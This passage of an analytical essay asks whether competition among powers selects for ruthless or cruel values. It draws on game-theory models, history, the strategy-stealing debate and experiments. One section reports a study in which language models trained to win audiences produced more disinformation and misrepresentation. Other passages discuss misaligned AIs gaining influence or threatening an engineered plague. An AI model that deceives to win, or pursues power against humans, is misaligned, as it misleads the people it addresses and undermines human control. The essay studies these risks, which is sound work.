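Their help can lead to long, deadly wars. If outsiders step in only when the weaker side has little land left, the result may be a "hot peace" with skirmishes along a fixed border. If they step in somewhat earlier, both sides can recover enough to attack again, and the war may go back and forth for decades. The chapter lists six such wars since 1945, including those in Vietnam, Lebanon and Syria, with 86 to 400 deaths per 100,000 people each year. In its four main examples of hot peace, such as Korea since 1950, the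 rate was between 0 and 26.

*Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) also examines which kinds of rivals last. Their newer model has two societies, each with a military elite and a commercial elite. In an extractive society, the military elite rules and takes 1 unit from the commercial elite. In an inclusive society, the commercial elite rules and gives up a smaller amount. If one society conquers the other, its military elite collects another unit from the conquered land, but its commercial elite gains nothing, so inclusive societies have little reason to attack. As a result, when the two kinds meet, the extractive one is more likely to prevail.

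Yet two inclusive societies can outlast everything else. If one of them conquers the other, the conquered merchants have a lot to gain by rebelling, and the merchants who rule the conqueror have no reason to stop them. The balance of power soon returns. This requires strong outsiders and weak fortifications. An inclusive society's main advantage is that its rulers defend it hard because they have a lot to lose. That effort matters less behind strong walls, which hold off an attacker even when the defenders do little.

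The society must also be very inclusive. If τ is above about 0.38, inclusive societies never prevail in the long run. If τ is 0.2, they can prevail only if fortifications score below 0.48 on a scale from 0, where the outcome depends entirely on the defenders' effort, to 1, where their effort has no effect.

The model has three possible long-run outcomes:

| Outsiders | Fortifications | What lasts |
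|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong or weak | One extractive power |
| Strong | Strong | Two extractive powers |
| Strong | Weak | Two inclusive powers, if τ is low enough |

A mixed pair, with one extractive and one inclusive power, never lasts. This is a serious problem for averaging, because the conditions that let two powers survive also give them the same kind of institutions, so the second power adds very little protection.

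Levine and Modica compared the model with 15 periods of Chinese, Indian and European history, and it correctly predicted 14. Under the least favourable assumptions about uncertain population figures, it correctly predicted 12. But only two periods, Song China and Renaissance Europe, were inclusive, and they classified all the periods themselves. Their view of the outsiders also seems to have changed. In 2013 they treated the Mongols as a minor influence because Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's population, but in the 2022 paper they classed China's outsiders as strong from 221 to 1279.

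Inclusive institutions don't guarantee kindness, either. The term means only that merchants had more power than soldiers. Peasants had no lasting political power in any of these societies, and the European powers of the Renaissance conquered Malacca and Mexico. Levine and Modica say that the model stops applying after the sixteenth century, when Europe became a strong outsider to everyone else. The model is even harder to apply to a worldwide contest, since there might be no outsiders left to protect the weaker side.

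### Generous to one's own side, hostile to everyone else

War may also shape how people feel about each other. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) examines altruism, which means helping members of one's own group at a personal sacrifice, and parochialism, which means hostility to people outside it. Each tendency leaves a person worse off than someone without it, so we might expect natural selection to eliminate both.

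A made-up example shows how war could keep people with both tendencies from dying out. Suppose there are two groups of 100, with 80 such people in the first and 20 in the second. These people risk their lives for their own side and so have 5% fewer children than their neighbours. If the groups stay at peace and keep the same size, the overall share of such people falls from 50% to 49% in one generation. But if the first group attacks the second and takes half its land, so that the next generation numbers 150 in the first group and 50 in the second, the share rises to 64%.

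Using game theory and computer simulations of conditions that early humans probably faced, Choi and Bowles found that neither hostility toward other groups nor altruism could survive alone, but the two could evolve together by promoting conflict between groups. Altruists who felt no hostility would have no wars to win, and hostile people who cared only about themselves would start wars that nobody was willing to fight. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *With Love Comes War* reports that the share of all deaths caused by such conflicts was up to ten times the share caused by Europe's wars in the twentieth century.

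If human loyalties evolved this way, war made people both more generous to their own group and more hostile to outsiders. Adding more groups would not help a prisoner, since every group would share that hostility. However, the simulations show only that the combination could have evolved, and people hostile enough to start a war may still be far from wanting their enemies to suffer.

### Why fanatics are strong but often don't last

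Ideological fanatics take the combination to an extreme. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and colleagues, defines them by dogmatic certainty, hatred of an out-group and readiness to use any means. These fanatics resemble the zealots in Levine and Modica's handbook chapter, which assumes that the most powerful society is unstable. A leader may inspire fanatical soldiers, but they grow old, and their children are usually less willing to die for the cause.

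Levine and Modica use the fall of China's Qing dynasty as an example. The dynasty survived a series of rebellions between 1839 and 1910, some lasting years. Then in 1911, a movement of committed revolutionaries, coordinated by Sun Yat-sen, brought it down in less than a year. Sun soon lost power to the warlord Yuan Shikai, whom Levine and Modica describe as less fanatical and more materialistic. Many factions then fought for about 35 years, until the Communists began the advance that gave them control of the mainland in 1949.

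Levine and Modica present the Communists as a group with potentially stable institutions, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts Mao among the worst fanatics in history. Mao and Stalin both ruled until they died. The regimes in North Korea and Iran, which the essay also classes as fanatical, have lasted since 1948 and 1979. Fanaticism can evidently last beyond its first generation of believers if a regime builds institutions that don't depend on everyone's enthusiasm.

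The essay gives several reasons why fanatics might gain an advantage. They have fewer moral constraints, so they can use methods that others refuse, as Iran did when it sent child soldiers to attack in human waves. Their threats are easier to believe. They also tend to spend more on weapons. Full democracies spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian regimes do, and North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its GDP on its military and nuclear programme. But the 40% figure covers authoritarian regimes in general, most of which are not fanatical.

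Ruthless methods don't always work. Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan carried out experiments that killed their subjects, but according to the essay, unethical research of this kind has never given a country a large advantage. The essay suggests this could change if future regimes could exploit digital minds, whose suffering might be profitable on a much larger scale.

Dogmatism more clearly hurts a society at war. Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and many of the scientists they drove out helped their enemies. ISIS wasted resources defending the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. Fanatics can limit the damage by letting experts think freely about weapons or by stealing technology from more open societies, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons despite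 its dogmas.

Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies, because they tend to regard rival fanatics as mortal enemies and moderates as corrupt. They can still cooperate for a while, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years before Hitler attacked. Liberal democracies form lasting alliances more easily because they can agree on procedures even when they disagree about policy.

Fanatics currently start from a very weak position. According to the essay, the three states clearly under fanatical rule are Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its GDP, while liberal democracies have roughly 75% of its GDP. If all three spent a quarter of their GDP on war, the total would be about 0.13% of world GDP. Liberal democracies would outspend them twelve to one by spending 2% of theirs.

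But fanatics can take over a strong state from within instead of defeating it from outside. The essay points out that most fanatical regimes came to power through coups or revolutions, where ruthlessness and devotion help more than they do in a long war between economies. A state could become rich and powerful under open institutions and then fall to people who despise those institutions. According to the essay, fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world, but fanatics could keep a small part of the future permanently.

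Advanced AI could shift this balance in either direction. Fanatics who insist that their AI systems share their dogmas may lose to rivals whose systems seek the truth. But the essay also warns that surveillance could make rebellion hopeless, and that life extension or uploading could let a dictator rule indefinitely. If soldiers never aged either, Levine and Modica's zealots would lose their main weakness, and the most powerful kind of society might also last.

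### Do democracies win more of their wars?

Harsh states do not seem to have had an advantage in modern wars. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies have been more successful in war than autocracies, at least over the last few centuries. Levine and Modica report in *Survival of the Weakest* that Reiter and Stam attribute this success to democracies choosing their wars more carefully.

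Michael Desch objects that democracies have had no particular advantage in war over several millennia, and that material superiority decides wars. Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long studied battles from the last hundred years and found that, after allowing for factors such as material strength, democracies did worse than autocracies. On this evidence, democracies may have won largely because they were richer. If so, democracies would still have an advantage in war as long as free institutions keep making countries rich, but that wouldn't protect a poor democracy from a rich dictatorship.

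Levine and Modica argue that their model is compatible with democracies having a good record in war. In the model, extractive societies prevail because they have more reason to start wars, even if they are no better at fighting them. An inclusive society that fights mostly in self-defence could win a larger share of its wars and still be more likely to disappear, because it rarely takes land.

The share of wars won can mislead, because a state that wins a smaller share may still win more wars. Suppose two equally strong states each have ten opportunities to attack a neighbour. The attacker has a 75% chance of winning in four of them and a 35% chance in the other six. The careful state fights only the four with better odds and wins three on average, or 75%. The reckless state fights all ten and wins about five, or 51%.

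If each victory gains a province and each defeat loses one, the careful state gains two provinces on average and the reckless state gains almost nothing. But if a defeat loses less than about half as much land as a victory gains, the reckless state gains more land than the careful one, even though it loses nearly half its wars.

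## Can a power compete ruthlessly and keep its own values?

A kind power can build the same weapons as a cruel one and reinvest just as much of its income. Competition might then make the two behave alike for centuries without changing what either would do after winning. In that case, rivals' terminal values would stay as varied as they were at the start, so averaging across them would still work.

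Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) is the usual statement of this idea. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that the other 1% belongs to AIs with aims foreign to humanity's. He supposes that for any strategy the AIs could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that works about as well. If the humans split into 99 such groups, each group should expect as much influence as the AIs, so humans should keep 99% of the influence. He credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

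The name comes from games such as noughts and crosses. The second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, and the extra mark would do no harm.

The argument works only if the influence is flexible, meaning its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money, land and computing power are flexible. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and a charity that wants to cure disease can buy shares in the same company, and the only difference is who gets the profits.

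The assumption implies that bad values survive competition as well as good ones do. If ten powers each have an independent 10% chance of being cruel when the contest starts, each still has that chance when it ends. Christiano notes, however, that common values have one advantage, because helping people who agree with you works better when there are many of them. A majority can therefore copy a minority's strategies, but a minority can't always copy a majority's. He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and doesn't think it is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from.

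### Races that everyone would rather stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He began by separating work from the values that direct it. A guard hired by parents to protect their children, for example, does work directed by the parents' values. Similarly, humans might be very bad at fighting or earning money in a world of advanced AI and still have AI systems that compete on their behalf. Carlsmith then asked whether good values would be a handicap even if AI systems did the competing.

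He distinguished two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate well enough. Some races, as in the security dilemma, leave every participant worse off than an available alternative. They would all prefer to stop, so an agreement they trust can end the race. In other contests, good values put their holder at a disadvantage, and the rival who benefits has no reason to give up that advantage.

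A small model shows the difference. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, proposed it in the discussion under *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of its resources in the race and takes a share of the new galaxy in proportion to what it burned. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A finishes with

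(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Each power does best by burning 0.25, half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have finished with 1.

Now suppose that A has power-maximising values, so it wants growth and control for their own sake. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts", though he later regretted the term because it makes them sound like pests. If A cares only about how much of the new galaxy it takes, it will burn everything it has. B's best response is to burn about 0.21, which leaves A with 71% of the new galaxy and B with a total of 0.59.

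A and B could still agree not to burn anything, but A would demand at least the 71% it could win by racing. B would be better off conceding up to 91% than racing. An agreement would therefore prevent the waste but leave A with most of the new territory. If A enjoyed the burning itself, as Carlsmith's locusts do, B couldn't persuade it to stop.

Carlsmith gives the example of a power that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Any power that wanted the galaxy for something, even paperclips, would hate to do this. He is optimistic that agreements can prevent many wasteful races, but thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well fail against power maximisers.

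This failure is especially bad for averaging because it affects terminal values. Carlsmith suggests that even valuing power slightly for its own sake could be an advantage. If so, selection would push powers with very different aims in the same direction, long before any of them became a pure power maximiser.

### Scruples, weaknesses and caution

Moral rules can be a handicap too. A power that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that depends on lying or stealing. Even a power without such rules may find that a strategy works against its own goals. If the most productive economy ran on mass suffering, a power that wanted to prevent suffering could not adopt it without causing more. The success of liberal democracies gives some reassurance, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers only about a century and a few of the possible political systems.

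If competition favored powers with fewer scruples, the average power would become more ruthless, but the survivors would not necessarily want the same things. A power willing to lie can do so for almost any purpose. The survivors might still disagree about whether to build hospitals or prisons once they had won.

Good values may also require a power to protect something fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and Christiano notes that humans couldn't make the same threat. He adds that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so they could be the more vulnerable side.

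If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can also redirect it by changing the owner's mind. Christiano imagines that people might be easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than to a subtle one. Terminal values could then converge without any fighting, because every power's citizens would hear the same persuasive arguments. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but many would find that too great a sacrifice.

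Human control can also slow an AI down. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and that people may not understand a rival's best strategies well enough to copy them. Christiano replied that the user need not understand the details and could simply ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep that influence under the user's control.

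Carlsmith adds that less reflective agents may have an advantage even when they are making a mistake by their own standards. They might adopt a cruel method that would horrify them if they stopped to think about it.

Dai's main example is a game in which caution alone makes a power lose. At most one of two rivals, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and the ruin of both at 0. A values a victory for B at 2, but B values a victory for A at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B gets the same options, and pressing the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

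On its turn, B can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing the button and 1.5 from passing, so it will press. A can therefore expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes. A would get 1.8 by pressing first and 2 by surrendering, so it surrenders immediately. A had the same button as B and could have used it first, but it loses because it cares what happens to the world after a defeat. An agreement can't help, because any outcome better for one side would be worse for the other.

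But A surrenders only because it values B's victory at more than the 1.8 it could expect from pressing the button. If B were cruel, A might value B's victory at 0 and would then press. In this game, a cautious power gives way to rivals it can tolerate, but it takes a 40% risk of ruining everyone to stop one it can't. The danger is therefore a catastrophe in which nobody wins, rather than an easy victory for a cruel rival.

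### How large are these handicaps?

A handicap in growth matters more the longer a contest lasts. If moral scruples reduced a power's annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, its share of the world would fall from half to about 1% in 4,600 years.

The contest for territory would end sooner if defenders had a strong advantage. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80% for war in space. Targets are far apart, so whoever arrives first could protect them with few resources. The commenter estimated that letting power maximisers compete freely would then lose only about 20% of the future's value on average, but acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack, in which case defending them would take a lot of resources.

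Strong defences also make it more valuable to arrive first. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in his exchange with Dai that a power could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed using very little of its resources, so burning more would gain it almost nothing. Dai answered that it could use the extra resources for more ships, including warships. Greenblatt said he had not looked into the question seriously, and it remains unsettled.

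Copying a strategy also takes time. A commenter on Christiano's essay gave the example of a gunfighter who decides too late to copy his opponent's strategy of shooting first. Another replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist, not that anyone imitate a rival move by move. That reply is fair if both gunfighters know they are in a duel, but a power planning a surprise attack has an option that its unsuspecting victim lacks.

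At the talk, an audience member objected that many of these failures could hurt bad values as much as good ones. A fanatical power may have taboos of its own, and a selfish ruler has a fragile body to protect. Carlsmith conceded that it was a bit of a cheat to search all possible values for ones that would beat yours. Real competition might never produce them, which he took as a reason for hope. He also doubts that competitiveness forms a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

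Another audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. The outcome therefore depends on the preferences of whoever ends up with the money.

### What markets select for

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley answered this question for an idealised market. Traders can insure against or bet on any event, total resources are limited, and each trader plans ahead to maximise expected satisfaction. Blume and Easley found that a trader's long-run survival depends on how patient the trader is and how accurate their beliefs are. Other preferences, such as a dislike of risk, don't affect who survives.

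The reasoning depends on marginal utility, the value a trader places on one more unit of consumption. It is high for a trader who has little. Let β be the weight that a trader gives to the next period compared with this one, and let *p* be the probability that the trader gave to whatever event then happens. If traders A and B both follow their best plans, each period multiplies the ratio of A's marginal utility to B's by

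β_B *p*_B / (β_A *p*_A)

If A and B are equally patient and have the same beliefs, this equals 1, so the ratio never changes and neither trader dies out, whatever each likes to consume. If B is less patient or less accurate, the ratio tends to fall, meaning that A gains at B's expense.

With standard textbook preferences, a trader with a β of 0.96 gains about 1% a period on one with a β of 0.95. A trader who thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads loses about 2% a toss, on average, to an equally patient trader who knows the coin is fair. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel note in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that Alvaro Sandroni similarly showed that markets drive out people who make inaccurate predictions.

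In such a market, a patient sadist and a patient philanthropist would both survive. But patience depends partly on values. A power that wants to relieve suffering today must spend money that a rival could save. Christiano imagines AIs that hold 1% of the world's resources and spend all of it on influencing the long-run future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AIs would then have about 9% of that influence. He expects this to be a one-time loss, which the majority might recover by taxing savers. Dai objected that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

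The market result also assumes that traders keep their contracts and can't rob or threaten each other. Blume and Easley found that the result can fail even among honest traders if they can't insure against everything. Rival states are very different from these traders because there are few of them and each adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the others want.

### When it pays to be known as greedy

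When rivals can see what a power wants, its preferences can change how they treat it. Suppose two powers, A and B, share a resource. If A claims *x* units and B claims *y*, each unit is worth 12 − *x* − *y*, because heavy use degrades the resource. An ordinary power maximises the total value of its own claim, which for A is *x*(12 − *x* − *y*). A greedy power also wants expansion for its own sake, so it acts as if each unit it claimed were worth 3 more.

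The table shows the value that each power actually receives, leaving out any enjoyment of expansion.

| | A claims | B claims | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A greedy, and B knows it | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| A greedy, but B thinks A is ordinary | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both greedy, and both know it | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

When B knows that A is greedy, it expects A to claim a lot and cuts its own claim. A therefore does better than an ordinary power would in its place. A greedy power also does better against a greedy rival, receiving 10 where an ordinary one would receive 9. If powers that receive more grow faster, greed will spread until both sides are greedy, although two ordinary powers would each have received 16. This resembles an arms race, except that the powers' terminal values have changed as well as their conduct.

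If B can't tell that A is greedy, B doesn't back down. A then claims too much and ends up worse off than an ordinary power. Strategy-stealing would work well in this case, because an ordinary power has nothing to gain by becoming greedy.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that visible preferences have effects like these in almost every game in a broad class. A slight departure from material self-interest barely lowers a power's payoff directly, because small errors near the best choice make little difference. But it can change a rival's behaviour enough to matter. If the greedy power overvalued each unit by only 0.3, it would gain about 0.38 when B knew about it and lose about 0.02 when B didn't. Some such departure almost always raises the material payoff, so selection will not leave a population that is purely self-interested in material terms.

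The proof requires that players choose from a continuous range of actions, that they see one another's preferences perfectly, and that more successful preferences spread. Heifetz and colleagues also give an example in which players see preferences imperfectly and material self-interest still doesn't take over.

The type of game determines which preferences gain, so competition could favour harsh values in some contests and kind ones in others. Greed works for A because B responds by claiming less. In a joint project where each side's effort encourages the other to do more, a reputation for generosity would help instead.

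A power might also get the benefit of greed without becoming greedy. Heifetz and colleagues point out that players can gain an advantage by hiring delegates whose preferences differ from their own. For example, a peaceful government could appoint a general known to love conquest. But the general will frighten rivals only if they believe the government won't overrule him, and a government that can't overrule its general may never get its power back.

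*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. The greedy outcome isn't efficient, since two powers that each claimed 3 units would receive 18 rather than 10.

The difference depends on which preferences can arise, and the example with greed allows only one kind of departure from self-interest. Suppose a new kind of power claims 5 units against a greedy rival but only 3 against its own kind. It receives 10 against the greedy rival and 18 against its own kind, so it will spread. These powers might be good to one another and indifferent to everyone else. An outcome that is efficient for two governments can be terrible for their prisoners, who are not players in the game.

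Dekel and colleagues find that when players can't see each other's preferences, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium. They also find that every strict equilibrium, in which anyone who changed course alone would do worse, is stable. These results mostly hold when there is a small chance of seeing preferences, though even a tiny chance can make some inefficient equilibria unstable. When preferences are hidden, selection acts only on behavior, so powers with quite different aims can do equally well if they behave alike.

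Secrecy could therefore help keep terminal values varied, even though it makes agreements harder to trust. AI systems that could inspect one another, as Millidge expects, would lose this protection, because rivals would respond directly to their values and selection could then act on them.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

In a well-known experiment, people could give up money to save a mouse's life. More of them did so when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with different designs gave conflicting results, so it was unclear whether competition makes people less moral.

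In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested how much the measured effect of competition on moral behavior depends on the design of the experiment. They invited research teams to propose online experiments, each with a competitive version and a control version. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of these designs, about 400 to each.

Competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an average effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). A randomly chosen competitor would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen member of a control group about 52% of the time. This may be an overestimate. In four designs, dropout rates seemed to differ between the competition and control groups, and the estimated effect for the other 41 designs was −0.066.

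The results varied far more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams rated most highly showed no clear evidence of harm.

Some experiments come closer than others to measuring values. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and anyone who reported a higher score than another participant earned an extra £0.70. Lying helped people win, so those who lied more under competition may simply have been responding to the bonus. In another, groups of 25 competed at a computer task for a £10 prize, and then each person decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. Giving less couldn't help anyone win, so a drop in donations would suggest competing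 had changed how people felt, at least for a few minutes.

People's moral choices could affect whether they won in 26 of the designs but not in the other 19. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups of designs, though they warn that they had limited statistical power to detect one. We therefore can't tell from the study whether competition changed people's attitudes or only their incentives.

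As a rough illustration, we can put these numbers into the common-cause model. Suppose all the powers face the same kind of contest, we don't know which kind, and its effect on their values varies as much as the effects in these experiments. The correlation between the powers would be only about 0.03, and ten powers would still count as eight independent ones. But the participants competed briefly against strangers for small sums. Generations of rivalry between states could have a much larger effect, and experiments of this kind can't rule that out.

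Losing may do more harm to values than competing does. One of the 45 teams reported in The Conversation (2023) that the losers of its number-guessing game became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. This came from an exploratory analysis that nobody had yet replicated, but it fits the AI race experiment in which players turned to unsafe development after falling behind. If powers behave the same way, competition will do the most damage to the values of those that are losing, and there will be many of them if only one power can win.

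### Language models trained to win over an audience

Training an AI system to compete changes the system itself, whereas people usually leave an experiment much as they arrived. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred.

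El and Zou used two training methods. Both taught the models to write more like the winning messages, and the second also taught them to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then tested the models on new subjects and had a more capable model, GPT-4o, check the messages for problems. The table shows the results for the second method.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
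|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Most of the increases were small. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, is an increase of about three percentage points.

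The training made the messages more popular. The trained Qwen won 57.5% of the social media contests against its untrained version. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama, and the people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

However, success didn't always require dishonesty. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only 50.5% of contests against the untrained version, so the extra deception barely helped. Some of the dishonesty may therefore be a side effect of the training rather than necessary for winning.

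The experiment is stronger evidence that competition can worsen conduct than that it makes competitors more alike. The gap between the two models' rates of disinformation in social media posts shrank from 6.1 points to 0.7. But the gap in populist rhetoric grew from 3.7 points to 4.9, and the other gaps barely changed. Two models are also too few to show much about convergence.

Because training changed the models' internal settings, they might keep writing this way even when no audience was choosing between messages. That is closer to a change of values than a person's decision to lie for a bonus is. But a model that exaggerates in a sales pitch hasn't necessarily acquired a general tendency to deceive, and El and Zou tested the models only on the tasks used in training. They cite work in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples made models behave badly in unrelated situations,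 so a broader change is possible.

A power that relied on such systems would find strategy-stealing harder than it looks. Even if it started with kind values, training its AI systems to do whatever wins could change the systems' values. To prevent this, the power would have to keep checking and correcting those values, while a rival that didn't care what its systems valued could spend the same resources on winning.

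## Would the winning values call for deliberate suffering?

If competition leaves every surviving power with much the same harsh values, the result could still take several forms. The powers might fill the universe with machinery that experiences nothing, as in Bostrom's scenario of the mindless outsourcers. They might keep enormous numbers of conscious workers in misery because that was the most efficient way to run an economy. Or they might create suffering because they valued it for its own sake.

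In Baumann's terms, the workers' misery would be an incidental s-risk, and the empty world would not be an s-risk. Only powers that wanted suffering for its own sake would pose a lasting agential s-risk.

The arguments about arms races, population growth and war mostly suggest that the winners will be ruthless, in the sense that they will ignore a prisoner's pain if it gets in their way, not that they will seek pain out. In a small model of this difference, a power chooses how much suffering *s* to cause. Its output is 10 + 4*s* − *s*² if pain is useful up to a point, and 10 − *s*² if pain is useless. The power maximises its output minus *ws*, where *w* measures how much it minds suffering and is 2 for a humane power, 0 for an indifferent one and −2 for a cruel one.

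| | Suffering if pain is useful | Output if pain is useful | Suffering if pain is useless | Output if pain is useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane | 1 | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| Indifferent | 2 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| Cruel | 3 | 13 | 1 | 9 |

Selection for output pushes *w* towards zero from both sides. When pain is useful, the cruel power loses as much by causing too much pain as the humane power loses by causing too little. When pain is useless, only the cruel power falls behind. The indifferent power wins or ties for first place in both cases, so the amount of suffering in a fully competitive world depends on how useful suffering is.

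### What a world of power maximisers might contain

In his talk, Carlsmith said that people often imagine power maximisers as grey goo that copies itself without experiencing anything, and that this picture may be too bleak. To spread between the stars, power maximisers would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and fight intelligent opponents, so they would probably be very intelligent and keep learning. An audience member suggested that a superintelligence could release a mindless blight in each new galaxy. Carlsmith accepted that this was possible but thought a blight might not last against clever rivals.

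Whether each thing we value would survive depends on how closely it is tied to power. Carlsmith thinks consciousness has a reasonable chance, because it may come with any mind that can model itself and the world. He is less hopeful about pleasure, though it might accompany getting what one wants. He doesn't find missiles especially beautiful, which counts against some people's hope that beauty is just good function. Powers that need each other would still benefit from cooperating, but this gives them no reason to be kind to the weak.

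Such a world might also be varied, with new strategies constantly appearing, as in an ecosystem. Carlsmith compares it to nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. He concludes that unrestrained competition is likely enough to be very bad that we shouldn't just let it happen.

The survival of consciousness would rule out a world without experience, but it would also leave suffering possible, since only conscious beings can suffer. If awareness helps a mind compete and enjoyment does not, the winners could depend on huge numbers of beings that suffer a great deal and enjoy little.

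### Will the cheapest methods be painless?

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, a post on the EA Forum, gives an optimistic answer. It describes people as "not evil, just lazy", meaning that they cause suffering mainly when that is the easiest way to get what they want. Better technology should make painless methods easier. Trucks replaced mules, meat grown without animals could replace factory farms, and machines could harvest cocoa without slaves. Some shoppers already pay more for food they believe involves less cruelty, and no large group pays more for extra cruelty.

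Chicken farming shows how long the improvement can take. Technology made the cheapest method crueller before offering any prospect of making it kinder. Farmers once had to let chickens outside some of the time to prevent vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep them indoors for life, and antibiotics let farmers pack them so tightly that each now has about two thirds of a sheet of paper to stand on.

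Commenters on the post pointed out that owners of digital minds might use pain to motivate or punish them, experiment on them, or put conscious characters into games for realism. If learning requires something like pain, even a well-treated digital worker might suffer. And if the population grows a thousandfold while the share that suffers falls by 90%, a hundred times as many beings will suffer.

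All of this suffering would be a by-product, and those causing it would switch to a painless method if it were cheaper. The evidence from shoppers is more relevant to cruelty, since it suggests that most people would rather avoid causing suffering when doing so costs little. But shoppers don't hate chickens, and people have inflicted suffering on purpose on enemies they hate.

### What cruelty costs

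Carlsmith remarked that sadists need not be competitive. A power that uses resources to torment people has less left for growth or defence. Hanson applies similar reasoning to values in general in *On Evolved Values*, where he expects our descendants to discard cultural traits that hurt their reproduction, much as they would discard genetic diseases. A taste for useless cruelty should be one of those traits.

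An experiment shows on a small scale that some people will spend effort to hurt others. Participants could blast an innocent opponent with white noise (Medical Xpress, 2013). Among those who scored high on a "dark" personality trait, only the sadists turned up the noise once they realised that the opponent wouldn't fight back. They were also the only ones willing to spend extra time and effort for the chance to do it.

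*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) argues that some people's preferences are at least partly sadistic, meaning that they want there to be more suffering, at least under some conditions. The existence of such people shows that natural selection has not removed the trait, so either sadism has brought its bearers some advantage or selection against it has been weak.

Selection against cruelty would be very weak if cruelty took only a small share of a power's income. Suppose two powers each earn 5% a year on what they own, and one reinvests everything while the other spends 1% of its income on torture. The cruel power then grows at 4.95% a year. If it starts with half the world's wealth, its share takes about 9,200 years to fall to 1%. Throughout that time, 1% of a great power's income could pay for suffering on a larger scale than any past tyrant could have managed.

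If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, a patient sadistic power need not fall behind, because it can delay its cruelty until its position is secure. The argument that cruelty puts a power at a competitive disadvantage is therefore strongest for powers that are cruel during a long contest. It is weak for powers that can wait and for contests that end early.

### When cruelty might pay for itself

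The cost argument also fails if cruelty is profitable. The clearest case is forced labour. In Levine and Modica's model, punishing workers can strengthen a state when their work is easy to supervise. But the state in that model wants output, and it would stop punishing workers if a machine could do the same work more cheaply. Forced labour is therefore a good reason to expect suffering as a by-product, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to value suffering itself.

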